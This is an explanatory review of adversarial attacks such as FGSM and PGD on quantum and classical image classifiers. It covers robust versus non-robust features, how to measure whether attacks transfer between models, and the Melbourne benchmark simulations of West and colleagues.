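# Do attacks on quantum classifiers target robust features, and do they transfer to classical networks?

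## Adversarial attacks, quantum classifiers and transfer

An adversarial attack on an image classifier is a small change to an image that makes the classifier mislabel it, although a person would still label it correctly. Researchers have studied such attacks on ordinary ("classical") neural networks since the early 2010s and on quantum classifiers since about 2019. A quantum classifier writes an input into the state of a quantum computer, runs a trained circuit on that state and reads the class from measurements. The input is often an ordinary image, so an attacker can compute the change using the quantum model and then feed the altered image to a classical network.

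Researchers disagree about what attacks on quantum classifiers change in an image and, as a separate question, whether those changes also fool classical networks. In *Benchmarking Adversarially Robust Quantum Machine Learning at Scale*, West, Erfani and colleagues (2022) simulated quantum classifiers and reported that attacks on them changed recognisable parts of the picture (one filled in the gap between two trouser legs) and also fooled classical networks. In *A Comparative Analysis of Adversarial Robustness for Quantum and Classical Machine Learning*, Wendlinger, Tscharke and Debus (2024) attacked a quantum classifier that encodes images in the same way. They found that the changes were scattered across the whole image and did little harm to classical networks.

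### Computing an attack from gradients

Training a classifier means adjusting its parameters θ to lower a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that is large when the model gives little probability to the correct label y of the input x. An attacker leaves θ alone and adjusts x to raise the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat the attack as a maximisation over a set of allowed changes. With the usual limit on each pixel, the problem is

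$$\delta^{*} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

and the adversarial example is x + δ\*. The attack strength ε caps the change to any single pixel. On a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white, ε = 0.1 lets a mid-grey pixel of 0.5 move anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6.

Nobody can solve this maximisation exactly for a large network, so attackers approximate it. The cheapest approximation is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

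$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

FGSM makes each pixel brighter or darker by ε, choosing the direction that the gradient indicates will raise the loss. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, FGSM at ε = 0.25 raised the error rate to 99.9% for a simple linear classifier and 89.4% for a deeper network.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain the damage with a linear model. If the score is a weighted sum of n pixels and the weights have average size m, moving every pixel by ε in the harmful direction shifts the score by εmn. This shift grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes much. With 784 pixels, m = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the shift is 3.9. If each pixel instead changes by 0.1 in a random direction, the expected shift is zero. The typical shift, if the weights are all of equal size, is εm√n, or 0.14, which is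 28 times smaller. Random noise of the same size is therefore a natural baseline for an attack.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps where FGSM takes one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which clips every pixel back to within ε of its original value. The attacker recomputes the gradient at each step, so the attack can follow a curved loss surface. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from many random points around the same image and reached similar loss values each time. They took this as evidence, though not proof, that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They also used PGD for adversarial training, which runs the attack inside the training loop and chooses θ to minimise the average loss after the worst allowed perturbation.

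The attacks described so far are white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the model's parameters and can differentiate through the model. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a source model and applies it to a target model without using the target's gradients. Transfer attacks are usually weaker. The adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues kept more than 89% accuracy against the strongest white-box attacks they tried and more than 95% against transferred ones. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, the figures were 46% and 64%.

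### A quantum classifier in three steps

A qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, has a state with two amplitudes, one for each measurement outcome, 0 or 1. The squared sizes of the amplitudes are the probabilities of the outcomes, so they add up to one. A register of n qubits has 2ⁿ amplitudes. In *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Quantum Classifiers*, Dowling, West and colleagues (2024) describe the standard quantum classifier as three steps on such a register: encoding the input, applying a trained circuit, and measuring the qubits.

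Encoding turns the pixels into a quantum state. Amplitude encoding writes them straight into the amplitudes:

$$|\psi(x)\rangle = \frac{1}{\|x\|_2}\sum_{j=1}^{N} x_j\,|j\rangle$$

Amplitude encoding needs few qubits. West and colleagues fit a 28 × 28 greyscale image into 10 qubits, because its 784 pixels are fewer than the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 amplitudes available, and a 32 × 32 colour image with 3,072 values into 12. Dividing by ‖x‖₂ makes the squared amplitudes add up to one but also discards overall brightness, so an image and a copy with every pixel at half its value give the same state. However, preparing an arbitrary state of this kind generally takes a circuit whose depth grows exponentially with the number of qubits, and Wendlinger and colleagues judge the encoding not yet feasible for large inputs on actual hardware.

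The alternative is to use pixel values as the angles of rotation gates. In its simplest form, this needs one qubit per pixel, or 784 for an MNIST digit. Re-upload encoding needs far fewer. Pérez-Salinas, Cervera-Lierta and colleagues (2019), in *Data re-uploading for a universal quantum classifier*, proposed a circuit that alternates between loading the same data and processing it. A classical network can send copies of its input to many neurons, but quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state. *First quantum machine learning applications on an on-site room-temperature quantum computer* (2023) explains that loading the classical data again in consecutive gates avoids this restriction. Wendlinger and colleagues built a version in which 8 qubits pass through 32 layers with three rotation angles per qubit and layer, which makes 768 angles. Their images have 256 pixels, so each pixel enters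 three times. Each time, the circuit multiplies the pixel by a trainable weight and adds a trainable offset.

The second step is the trained circuit, a unitary (that is, reversible and length-preserving) operation U_θ made up of single-qubit rotations and of two-qubit gates that entangle the qubits. With amplitude encoding it comes after the data. With re-upload encoding the two are interleaved, and the trainable numbers sit in the same gates as the pixels. In the third step the experimenter measures one or more qubits over repeated runs and takes the average. For two classes the output is

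$$y_\theta(x) = \langle\psi(x)|\,U_\theta^{\dagger} Z\, U_\theta\,|\psi(x)\rangle$$

where Z is a measurement with outcomes +1 and −1, and the sign of the average is the predicted class. For more classes, a common choice is to measure one qubit per class and convert the averages into probabilities.

The encoding determines which functions of the image a quantum classifier can compute. With amplitude encoding, the output is a quadratic function of the normalised pixels. With re-upload encoding, it is a finite sum of sines and cosines whose frequencies depend on the encoding. Two quantum classifiers can therefore have quite different gradients, from which the attacks are computed.

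### From the circuit back to the pixels

FGSM and PGD work on quantum classifiers because they need only the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel. The chain rule gives this derivative, since the loss depends on the measured averages, the averages depend on the state, and the state depends on the pixels. Most experiments simulate the circuit on an ordinary computer, where standard software does the differentiation. In the tutorial *Adversarial attacks and robustness for quantum machine learning*, Wendlinger and Tscharke (2024) run PGD on a re-upload classifier in about a dozen lines of code. They start from a zero perturbation and take ten steps of 0.01, clipping at ε = 0.1, and accuracy on attacked training images drops to about 0.1. *Adversarially Robust Quantum Transfer Learning* (2025) summarises earlier demonstrations, on handwritten digits and phases of matter, that quantum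 classifiers are vulnerable to attack.

Ordinary backpropagation fails on a physical quantum computer because nobody can read out the intermediate states. Pira and Rebentrost (2026), in *Fundamentals of Quantum Machine Learning and Robustness*, describe the usual substitute, the parameter-shift rule, which runs the circuit once with one angle shifted up and once with it shifted down, then computes the exact derivative from the difference. In a re-upload circuit the pixel values are part of the angles, so the rule gives pixel gradients too. For the 768-angle circuit above, every PGD step on a single image requires 1,536 circuit settings, each run enough times to give a stable average. The number of runs is one reason to do such experiments in simulation.

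Changing every pixel by the same small ε moves the encoded state by different amounts under different encodings. Dowling and colleagues estimate that, for an image of N pixels, the state moves by roughly √N·ε with one qubit per pixel, or 28ε for a 28 × 28 image. With amplitude encoding it moves by roughly ε at any image size, because the encoding divides by the length of the image, which grows with √N just as the length of the perturbation does. This difference bears on how easily an attacker can fool the quantum model, but it doesn't show how the resulting perturbation affects other models.

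### Perturbing the image and perturbing the state

Researchers use "quantum attack" for two very different operations. In their survey *Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning*, Razavi-Far, Meymani and colleagues (2026) distinguish them by where the perturbation enters. An attacker can add a perturbation δ to the classical data before encoding, with a cap such as ε on its size. Or the attacker can alter the quantum state after encoding, in which case the cap applies to a distance between the original and altered states, such as the trace distance, which measures how well the best possible measurement could tell them apart.

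A classical network cannot take an altered quantum state as input, and such a state generally does not encode any image that could be used instead. For instance, an attacker who acts on the state directly can give its amplitudes imaginary parts, which no image produces under amplitude encoding. The dispute over transfer therefore concerns only pixel changes computed from a quantum classifier's gradients.

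### Robust and non-robust features

The claim that quantum attacks change "meaningful" features borrows its vocabulary from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one over the data. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if

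$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,y\cdot f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho$$

so that on average it has the same sign as the label. It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if this survives the worst allowed perturbation of every input:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) describes this second quantity as the feature's correlation with the label under attack. A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition with some margin but does not meet the second for any γ ≥ 0. It helps the model classify clean images, but an attacker can manipulate it to cause errors. Ordinary training selects features only for their usefulness, so it does not favor robust ones.

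A linear feature f(x) is a weighted sum of pixels with weights w. The worst perturbation lowers y·f(x) by exactly ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, so the feature's robust usefulness is ρ − ε‖w‖₁. For example, if two hypothetical features both have ρ = 0.6, but ‖w‖₁ is 2 for the first and 10 for the second, then at ε = 0.1 the first has a robust usefulness of 0.4, while the second has −0.4 and is non-robust. The brightness of a whole region reaches unit variance with small weights because neighbouring pixels rise and fall together, whereas a faint, fine-grained pattern needs large weights. This plausibly explains why robust features so often look like shapes.

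However, whether a feature is robust depends on ε. At ε = 0.4, the first feature also falls below zero, to −0.2. The formulas do not include human perception. A person may recognise what a perturbation depicts, but this is evidence about robustness only because of an empirical link between the two, which Ilyas and colleagues supported with experiments on classical networks.

The definitions also make the phrase "attacks that target robust features" harder to defend. A classifier's own score is a function of the input, so it counts as a feature. If a white-box attack at some ε makes nearly every prediction wrong, then y·f(x + δ) is negative for nearly every image, and its average is negative too unless a few images have outsized scores. The score is then non-robust at that ε, even if people can recognise what the perturbation depicts. A quantum classifier that fails on nearly every image under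 such an attack therefore cannot be relying only on features that are robust at that strength. Researchers can still reasonably make the weaker claim that the perturbation changes features which people recognise, or which would count as robust at a smaller ε.

Ilyas and colleagues propose that independently trained models learn similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses those features in one model also reverses them in the other. Even a later critique, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), grants that this view explains transferability well. But a perturbation that turned part of a minus sign into a plus sign would also mislead a second model, in this case through a robust feature. Successful transfer therefore shows that two models share something, but not whether they share robust or non-robust features.

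Failed transfer is also ambiguous, because the two models may use different features or the perturbation may not correspond to a feature at all. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that adversarial examples unrelated to features could exist, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls them adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots specific to one set of trained weights. Such a blind spot would probably not recur in a separately trained model.

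### Measuring transfer

To measure transfer, researchers compute perturbations on a source model, add them to test images, and record a target model's accuracy on those images. Wendlinger and colleagues use 100 images per attack and present the results for ε = 0.1 in a grid, with source models as rows and target models as columns. West and colleagues plot accuracy against ε for 250 images.

An accuracy under attack means little by itself. The target's accuracy on clean images gives the starting point. Its accuracy under random noise of the same ε shows how much of the fall any disturbance of that size would have caused. And its accuracy under an attack from a different classical network shows what a successful transfer looks like on this dataset at this strength. Suppose two classical networks both score 60% on images from the same quantum attack (all figures invented):

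| Accuracy of the target | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 92% | 92% |
| Random noise, same ε | 64% | 90% |
| Quantum attack | 60% | 60% |
| Attack from another classical network | 25% | 25% |

Both networks lost 32 points under the quantum attack. For network A, noise alone removes 28 points and the attack adds only 4, which is weak evidence of transfer at best. For network B, noise removes 2 points and the attack a further 30, so the perturbation must contain something that network B responds to. The classical attack lowers network B's score by 65 points beyond noise, so the quantum attack transfers a little under half as well.

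FGSM moves nearly every pixel by the full ε, so the fair comparison is noise that also moves every pixel by plus or minus ε. Noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε has the same maximum but is smaller on average, which makes the attack look stronger by comparison. With 100 images and a true accuracy near 50%, chance can shift the measured accuracy by about 10 percentage points either way (95% range), and with 250 images by about 6, so small gaps between cells of a grid deserve little weight.

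The target's accuracy under a white-box attack also helps interpret transfer results, and can reverse a ranking based on raw error rates. In an older classical experiment, Goodfellow and colleagues computed FGSM examples on an ordinary MNIST network and an adversarially trained one, then tested each set on the other network. Examples from the adversarially trained network caused 40.9% errors on the ordinary one, while those from the ordinary network caused 19.6% errors on the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network was the better source by raw error rate, but the ranking reverses when each rate is compared with white-box FGSM on the same target, which caused 89.4% errors on the ordinary network and 17.9% on the adversarially trained one. The first transfer caused less than half as many errors as the direct attack, and the second caused slightly more, which also means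 that one-step FGSM missed some errors it could have caused. Both networks were classical, so transfer between two models can be lopsided without either being quantum.

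## How adversarial training changes perturbations in classical networks

Attacks usually look like static on ordinary image networks but often look like parts of objects on adversarially trained ones. Researchers compare quantum attacks with this classical result. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) documented the difference in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, using MNIST, CIFAR10 and Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with related classes merged into broad ones such as "dog" and "fish". On each dataset, they compared a network trained in the ordinary way with networks trained against PGD.

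They first displayed the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel as an image. The ordinary networks' gradients had no visible pattern. The adversarially trained networks' gradients followed edges and other parts of the object that matter to a person, without any processing except scaling and clipping. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) introduced the current name for such gradients, "perceptually aligned", in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*

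Tsipras and colleagues then ran PGD with a large perturbation limit to make the changes easy to see. Attacks on ordinary networks produced noisy copies of the original image, while attacks on adversarially trained networks produced images that could pass for another class. The limit was 0.125 per pixel on CIFAR10, eight times the strength used in training, and 0.25 on Restricted ImageNet, fifty times the training strength. Perturbations this large can change what the image shows, as they acknowledge, so most of these images are not adversarial examples in the usual sense. The evidence also comes from inspecting example images, and they call the gradient experiments exploratory.

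### Why the gradients change

Tsipras and colleagues explain the difference with an artificial dataset. Each input has one strong coordinate, which equals the label y = ±1 with probability 95%, and d weak coordinates, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak coordinate has the correct sign only 51% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 has it 99.9% of the time, so ordinary training produces a classifier that relies on the average. An attacker who moves every coordinate by 2η = 0.06 against the label changes each weak mean from ηy to −ηy, and the accuracy of this classifier falls to 0.1%. A change of 0.06 is too small to flip the sign of the strong coordinate, so a classifier that uses only that coordinate is still 95% accurate. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with at least 99% accuracy on the clean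 data has at most 19% accuracy under the attack.

The gradient of a linear classifier's score is its list of weights. The averaging classifier therefore has a gradient spread evenly over 10,000 coordinates, while a classifier that uses only the strong coordinate has a nonzero gradient only in that coordinate. The contrast between static and recognisable shapes in the image experiments is plausibly a less clean version of the same difference.

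Ilyas and colleagues worked out a related case in which the gradient turns gradually. Their two classes are normal distributions with means μ and −μ and a shared covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the data vary in each direction. The most accurate classifier has the gradient Σ⁻¹μ. Dividing by the variance gives heavy weight to directions in which the data vary little, even if the classes barely differ there. Adversarial training leaves μ unchanged but, for attacks up to some limit, replaces Σ with

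$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2}$$

where I is the identity matrix and λ shrinks as the attack gets stronger. The identity term adds the same variance in every direction, which turns the gradient towards μ. For illustration, let μ = (1, 0.2) and let the two variances be 1 and 0.01. The ordinary gradient then points 76° away from μ, and at λ = 1 the robust gradient points 14° away. For images of two digits, μ is half the difference between the average image of one and the average image of the other, which a person would probably recognise.

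### Two experiments with altered training sets

Artificial data can show that non-robust features are possible, but not that real photographs contain them. Ilyas and colleagues tested whether they occur in photographs by changing the training images but not the training procedure.

In one experiment, they tried to remove non-robust features from CIFAR10. They adversarially trained a network, then built a new image for every training image x. They started from another training image, adjusted its pixels until the network's last hidden layer responded nearly as it did to x, and gave the result the label of x. They chose the starting image without regard to that label, so any features left over from it did not help predict the label. They then trained a new network on these images with standard training and tested it on the original test set. As a control, they repeated the procedure using a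 network with standard training to build the images.

These experiments measure attack strength by the Euclidean length of the perturbation rather than by a cap on the change to each pixel. A perturbation of length 0.5 spread evenly over a CIFAR10 image changes each of the 3,072 values by about 0.009.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Attack of length 0.25 | Attack of length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
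| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, images built with the adversarially trained network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, images built with an ordinary network (control) | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the stripped images gave a network substantial robustness, though far less than the adversarially trained network had. The control shows that the rebuilding procedure alone does not produce this robustness. The adversarially trained network was used to rebuild every image in the set, so the experiment resembles distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. Ilyas and colleagues got the same results with different architectures, so it is unlikely that the images merely encoded one network's weights.

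Their other experiment kept only the non-robust features. They took an image, chose a target class, and computed a perturbation of length at most 0.5 that made an ordinary network predict the target. They then labelled the perturbed image with the target class. For example, a photograph of a dog, changed too slightly for a person to notice, might be labelled a cat. When the targets were random, a new network trained only on these images scored 63.3% on clean, correctly labelled CIFAR10 images, where chance would give 10%. On Restricted ImageNet, the score was 87.9%.

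When the target classes are random, the perturbation may also add a little of the target's robust features. Goh measured this leakage and found that it could account for a small part of the accuracy. A stricter version of the experiment rules out this explanation by always relabelling a class as the next one in the list. Visible shapes are then consistently paired with the wrong label, so a network that learned from them would misclassify nearly every clean test image. The new network still scored 43.7% on CIFAR10 and 64.4% on Restricted ImageNet, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that predict the target class in clean photographs.

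### Why shared features make attacks transfer

The relabelling experiment supports the view of Ilyas and colleagues that attacks transfer because separately trained networks learn similar non-robust features. A pattern in real photographs of cats is useful to any network that learns to recognise cats. In the artificial dataset of Tsipras and colleagues, every highly accurate classifier has to use the weak coordinates, so shifting them against the label fools classifiers trained on independent samples.

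Ilyas and colleagues checked the explanation by training five architectures on the relabelled images, which they had computed using a ResNet-50 network. Attacks computed on ResNet-50 more often fooled the architectures that learned more from these images. Five architectures is a small sample, but Preetum Nakkiran's work also supports the explanation. Nakkiran constructed perturbations that do not transfer and found that they could not be used to train a good classifier.

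Under this explanation, the two models can have different designs, but both must be able to compute the shared patterns and gain accuracy from them. A quantum circuit may not meet these conditions.

### Slightly robust source models

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) found in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* that an adversarially trained network can be a better source of attacks on ordinary networks than another ordinary network. One might expect the opposite if ordinary networks share non-robust features. They computed attacks on versions of ResNet-50 adversarially trained at different strengths, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs and allowing each pixel to change by up to 16/255. The attacks were targeted, so they succeeded only if the other network predicted one chosen class. Random noise can make a network err but rarely produces one particular class out of 1,000, so general damage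 to the image is unlikely to explain a success.

The columns below give the training strength of the source as a Euclidean length. A length of 0.1, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour photograph, changes each colour value by only about a fifteenth of one brightness level out of 255. The last two targets are transformers, which process an image very differently from ResNet-50, and CLIP was also trained on a different task, matching images to captions.

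| Target network | Ordinary source | Source trained at 0.1 | Source trained at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| Xception | 45.9% | 77.2% | 56.1% |
| DenseNet121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

For the convolutional targets (the first three rows), success peaked near 0.1 and then fell as the source became more robust. Springer and colleagues suggest that a very robust source ignores many of the non-robust features that ordinary targets depend on, so attacks computed on it do not alter those features. Attacks from an ordinary source did not transfer at all to adversarially trained targets, but success against these targets rose substantially as the source became more robust.

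A further test complicates the account of Ilyas and colleagues. Springer and colleagues altered one image until the source network's last hidden layer responded to it as it did to a second image, then measured how similar the target network's responses to the two images were. With VGG16 as the target, the similarity (1 is a perfect match) was 0.33 for an ordinary source, 0.53 for a source adversarially trained at 0.1 and 0.33 for one trained at 5. Ordinary networks therefore seem to share fewer features than the success of attacks transferred between them suggests. These attacks may transfer through a small number of very vulnerable features, while a slightly robust network shares many more features with ordinary networks.

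Wang, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers in Physical-World Adversarial Examples*, built robust features into the attack. They encoded images of the target class and adjusted the encodings until three networks still recognised the decoded images despite added noise. They then laid these features over the parts of a clean photograph that mattered most to the three networks, and trimmed changes that the attack didn't need. The attack succeeded more often than four earlier methods on all nine networks not used to build it. Its success rate was 65% against at most 33% on one wide ResNet, 30% against 17% on GoogleNet, and 18% against 8% on a vision transformer.

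This fits the idea that robust features transfer, but it is weaker evidence than the comparison by Springer and colleagues. The perturbations have no fixed ε, the four rivals are attacks designed for the physical world (such as stickers and reflected light), and the search for features used added noise instead of the worst-case perturbation in the formal definition. The methods differ in several ways, so we can't attribute the gain to robust features alone.

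### Readable gradients without robustness

The link between robustness and readable gradients also appears outside adversarial training. Kaur and colleagues found readable gradients under randomized smoothing, which trains a network on noisy images and averages its predictions over many noisy copies of the input. In 2026, *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* examined attacks that try to reconstruct training images and reported that more robust networks generally had gradients with more recognisable structure.

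Realistic images fill only a thin region, or manifold, of the space of all pixel combinations. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) attributes readable gradients to robustness against perturbations that leave this region. If such perturbations barely affect the output, the gradient has to run mostly along the region, towards other realistic images. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) studies the set of images that a network accepts as examples of a concept. For CLIP, typical members of the set for "a photo of a bedroom" look like noise. More robust networks have sets with fewer dimensions.

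In these results, robustness leads to readability. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the reverse by training networks directly for perceptually aligned gradients, and the networks became significantly more robust. *DeepDefense* (2025) also uses gradient alignment as a defence. It argues that if the gradient is parallel to the input, a very small step at right angles to the input leaves the loss unchanged. This argument doesn't cover steps along the gradient, which an attacker would choose.

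Readable gradients can help, but a network that has them may still be robust only to weaker attacks. In *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020) adversarially trained CIFAR10 networks at several strengths and compared their gradients by eye. Even the network trained at 1/255 had readable gradients, and large attacks on it often produced images resembling another class. This network kept 34.3% accuracy under PGD at 4/255 but only 4.5% at 8/255, where the network trained at 8/255 kept 47.4% and an ordinary network kept 0%.

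A more striking case comes from a defence called Ensemble Everything Everywhere, which combines predictions from several layers of a network looking at noisy copies of the image at several resolutions. Starting from a blank image, an unlimited attack on this model towards "cat" draws something cat-like. The defence also kept 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR10 against AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, at ε = 8/255. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, brought this down in stages on 100 test images. PGD with 500 steps left 54.0%. They then replaced the rule that combines the layers with a plain average, computed the attack on this simpler model and transferred it to the original, which left 32.6%. Averaging the gradient over the model's internal randomness left 27.5%, and further tuning 11.3%. (A bug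 in an earlier version of their report had allowed perturbations ten times too large; these are the corrected figures.)

The original evaluation had failed because of gradient masking. The gradient did not point towards the nearest adversarial examples, so attacks that followed it missed them. The transferred attack did more damage than the direct one, which was a symptom of this masking. Some of the final perturbations were still readable, including one that made a cat look like a dog, but others were not. Zhang and colleagues conclude that readable gradients are not a reliable sign of robustness.

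Pictures of gradients can also mislead because an ordinary classifier's gradients can be altered arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy, a 2021 result by Srinivas and Fleuret that *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites. For example, adding the same function of the image to every class score changes each score's gradient but not the predicted probabilities. This does not change the gradient of the loss, which FGSM and PGD follow, so a picture of an actual perturbation is better evidence than a picture of one score's gradient.

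### Three signs of reliance on robust features

Researchers have treated readable perturbations, high accuracy under white-box attacks on the model itself, and wide transfer as signs that a model relies on robust features. Of these, only accuracy relates directly to the definition of a robust feature. If a model stays correct on nearly every image under the worst perturbation of size ε, its score is robust at that ε, apart from the earlier exception for a few outsized scores. However, a weak attack can miss the worst perturbation and overstate the accuracy. For Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a standard attack overstated it by about 50 percentage points.

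| Observed sign | Readable perturbations follow? | High accuracy under own attack follows? | Wide transfer follows? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable perturbations | – | No: Zhang and colleagues found 11% | No: very robust sources transfer less well to ordinary networks |
| High accuracy under own attack | Usually, in image networks | – | No, for the same reason |
| Wide transfer | No: static-like attacks on ordinary networks also transfer | No: ordinary networks are good sources and fall to about 0% | – |

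"Usually" here refers to an observed pattern that theory supports only in simplified settings. The entries for transfer depend on which networks the attack is tested on. An attack made on a very robust source model may fail on ordinary networks but still fool adversarially trained ones, so testing only on ordinary networks could miss reliance on robust features.

A classifier whose perturbations are readable and fool many ordinary networks most resembles the slightly robust networks of Aggarwal, Springer and their colleagues. Comparing a quantum classifier with a strongly robust network also requires measuring the quantum classifier's accuracy under a white-box attack at the same ε.

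## The Melbourne benchmark: readable perturbations and one-way transfer

The claim that attacks on quantum classifiers change meaningful parts of an image goes back to one set of simulations by West and colleagues at the University of Melbourne. They released a preprint in November 2022, and *Physical Review Research* published the work in 2023. Earlier researchers had mostly used full access to the model to attack quantum classifiers trained on shrunken digits or other simple two-class problems. West and colleagues used full-sized images from four datasets and tried each attack on both quantum and classical models.

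### Models and data

The models had to distinguish ten classes each in MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 greyscale pictures of clothing. West and colleagues used only the ships and trucks from CIFAR, to reduce the computation needed for training. The fourth dataset, Celeb-A, consists of colour photographs of faces, and the task was to decide whether the person had black hair.

The quantum classifiers used amplitude encoding, on 10 qubits for greyscale images and 12 for colour ones, with unused amplitudes set to zero. Each layer of the circuit rotated every qubit by three trainable angles and then entangled neighbouring qubits. A 200-layer circuit on 10 qubits therefore has 200 × 10 × 3 = 6,000 parameters. After the last layer, West and colleagues took the average of Z on one qubit per class and predicted the class with the highest average. They trained circuits of 200, 500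 and 1,000 layers, but used 1,000 layers only on the greyscale datasets.

They compared these circuits with two classical networks. ConvNet has three convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones, and ResNet18 is a standard, deeper image network. The accuracies below are for clean images.

| | ConvNet | ResNet18 | 200-layer circuit | 500-layer circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (greyscale) | about 1 million | about 10 million | 6,000 | 15,000 |
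| Parameters (colour) | about 1 million | about 10 million | 7,200 | 18,000 |
| MNIST | 100% | 99.2% | 83.2% | 91.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 93.2% | 90.0% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| CIFAR, ships and trucks | 94.4% | 84.0% | 76.4% | 81.2% |
| Celeb-A, black hair | 81.6% | 78.8% | 76.8% | 78.0% |

West and colleagues label these figures as training accuracies, but each is a multiple of 1/250, so they probably come from the 250 test images used in the rest of the experiment. They describe the quantum accuracies as quite close to the classical ones. This is fair for Celeb-A, where five percentage points separate the best model from the worst. But on Fashion-MNIST, the circuits made nearly four times as many errors as ConvNet. Extra layers had little effect on accuracy or robustness, and they suggest that such general-purpose circuits may not suit images.

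All the circuits ran as simulations, and the main results assume no noise. With 39 gates per layer and a few thousand more to load the image, a 200-layer circuit needs up to about 10,000 gates, more than the quantum hardware of the time could handle. West and colleagues also simulated three kinds of noise on MNIST. Depolarising noise, which sometimes replaces the state with a completely random one, had no effect on accuracy because it shrinks all ten averages by the same factor, so the same one remains highest. Bit flips at a rate of 0.5% reduced accuracy slightly, and amplitude damping, in which qubits decay towards their lowest-energy state, reduced it greatly.

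### Transfer in four directions

West and colleagues computed PGD, FGSM and AutoAttack perturbations on ConvNet and on the 200-layer circuit, then measured how each model's accuracy fell as ε grew. The three methods gave similar results. West and colleagues plot these results as curves and describe them mostly in words.

As expected, attacks transferred between the classical networks. Attacks on ConvNet quickly lowered its own accuracy, and ResNet18's accuracy also fell quite rapidly despite its different design.

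Attacks on the 200-layer circuit also lowered its own accuracy and that of a separately trained 500-layer circuit, but they transferred less strongly than attacks between the classical networks. West and colleagues suggest that the transfer was weaker perhaps because the two circuits share a design. This explanation is puzzling, since one would normally expect models of the same design to share more features, which should help transfer.

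Attacks transferred between the quantum and classical models in only one direction. Under attacks computed on ConvNet, the 200-layer circuit kept what West and colleagues call reasonable accuracy, even at ε = 0.2 and above. At ε = 0.2, a pixel can change by up to 51 of its 255 brightness levels. Attacks computed on the circuit reduced the accuracy of both classical networks.

Later work has given mixed support to the finding that quantum models resist classical attacks. *Adversarially Robust Quantum Transfer Learning* contrasts this finding with an earlier experiment in which classical attacks fooled quantum classifiers. *A hardware efficient quantum residual neural network without post-selection* (2026) reports the Melbourne pattern for a different quantum model, which was vulnerable to FGSM attacks generated against it but largely stable on MNIST under attacks generated against a classical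 network.

The other half, in which quantum attacks fool classical networks, needs a comparison with random noise, which the transfer experiments lack. *Towards quantum enhanced adversarial robustness in machine learning*, a 2023 review by West, Tsang and colleagues, largely the same group, provides a partial substitute. It plots the accuracy of a convolutional network on MNIST under PGD, FGSM and random perturbations, and the random ones did not fool the network. On MNIST, the size of the perturbation alone therefore probably doesn't explain why quantum attacks fool ConvNet. The review has no such curve for the other three datasets or for ResNet18.

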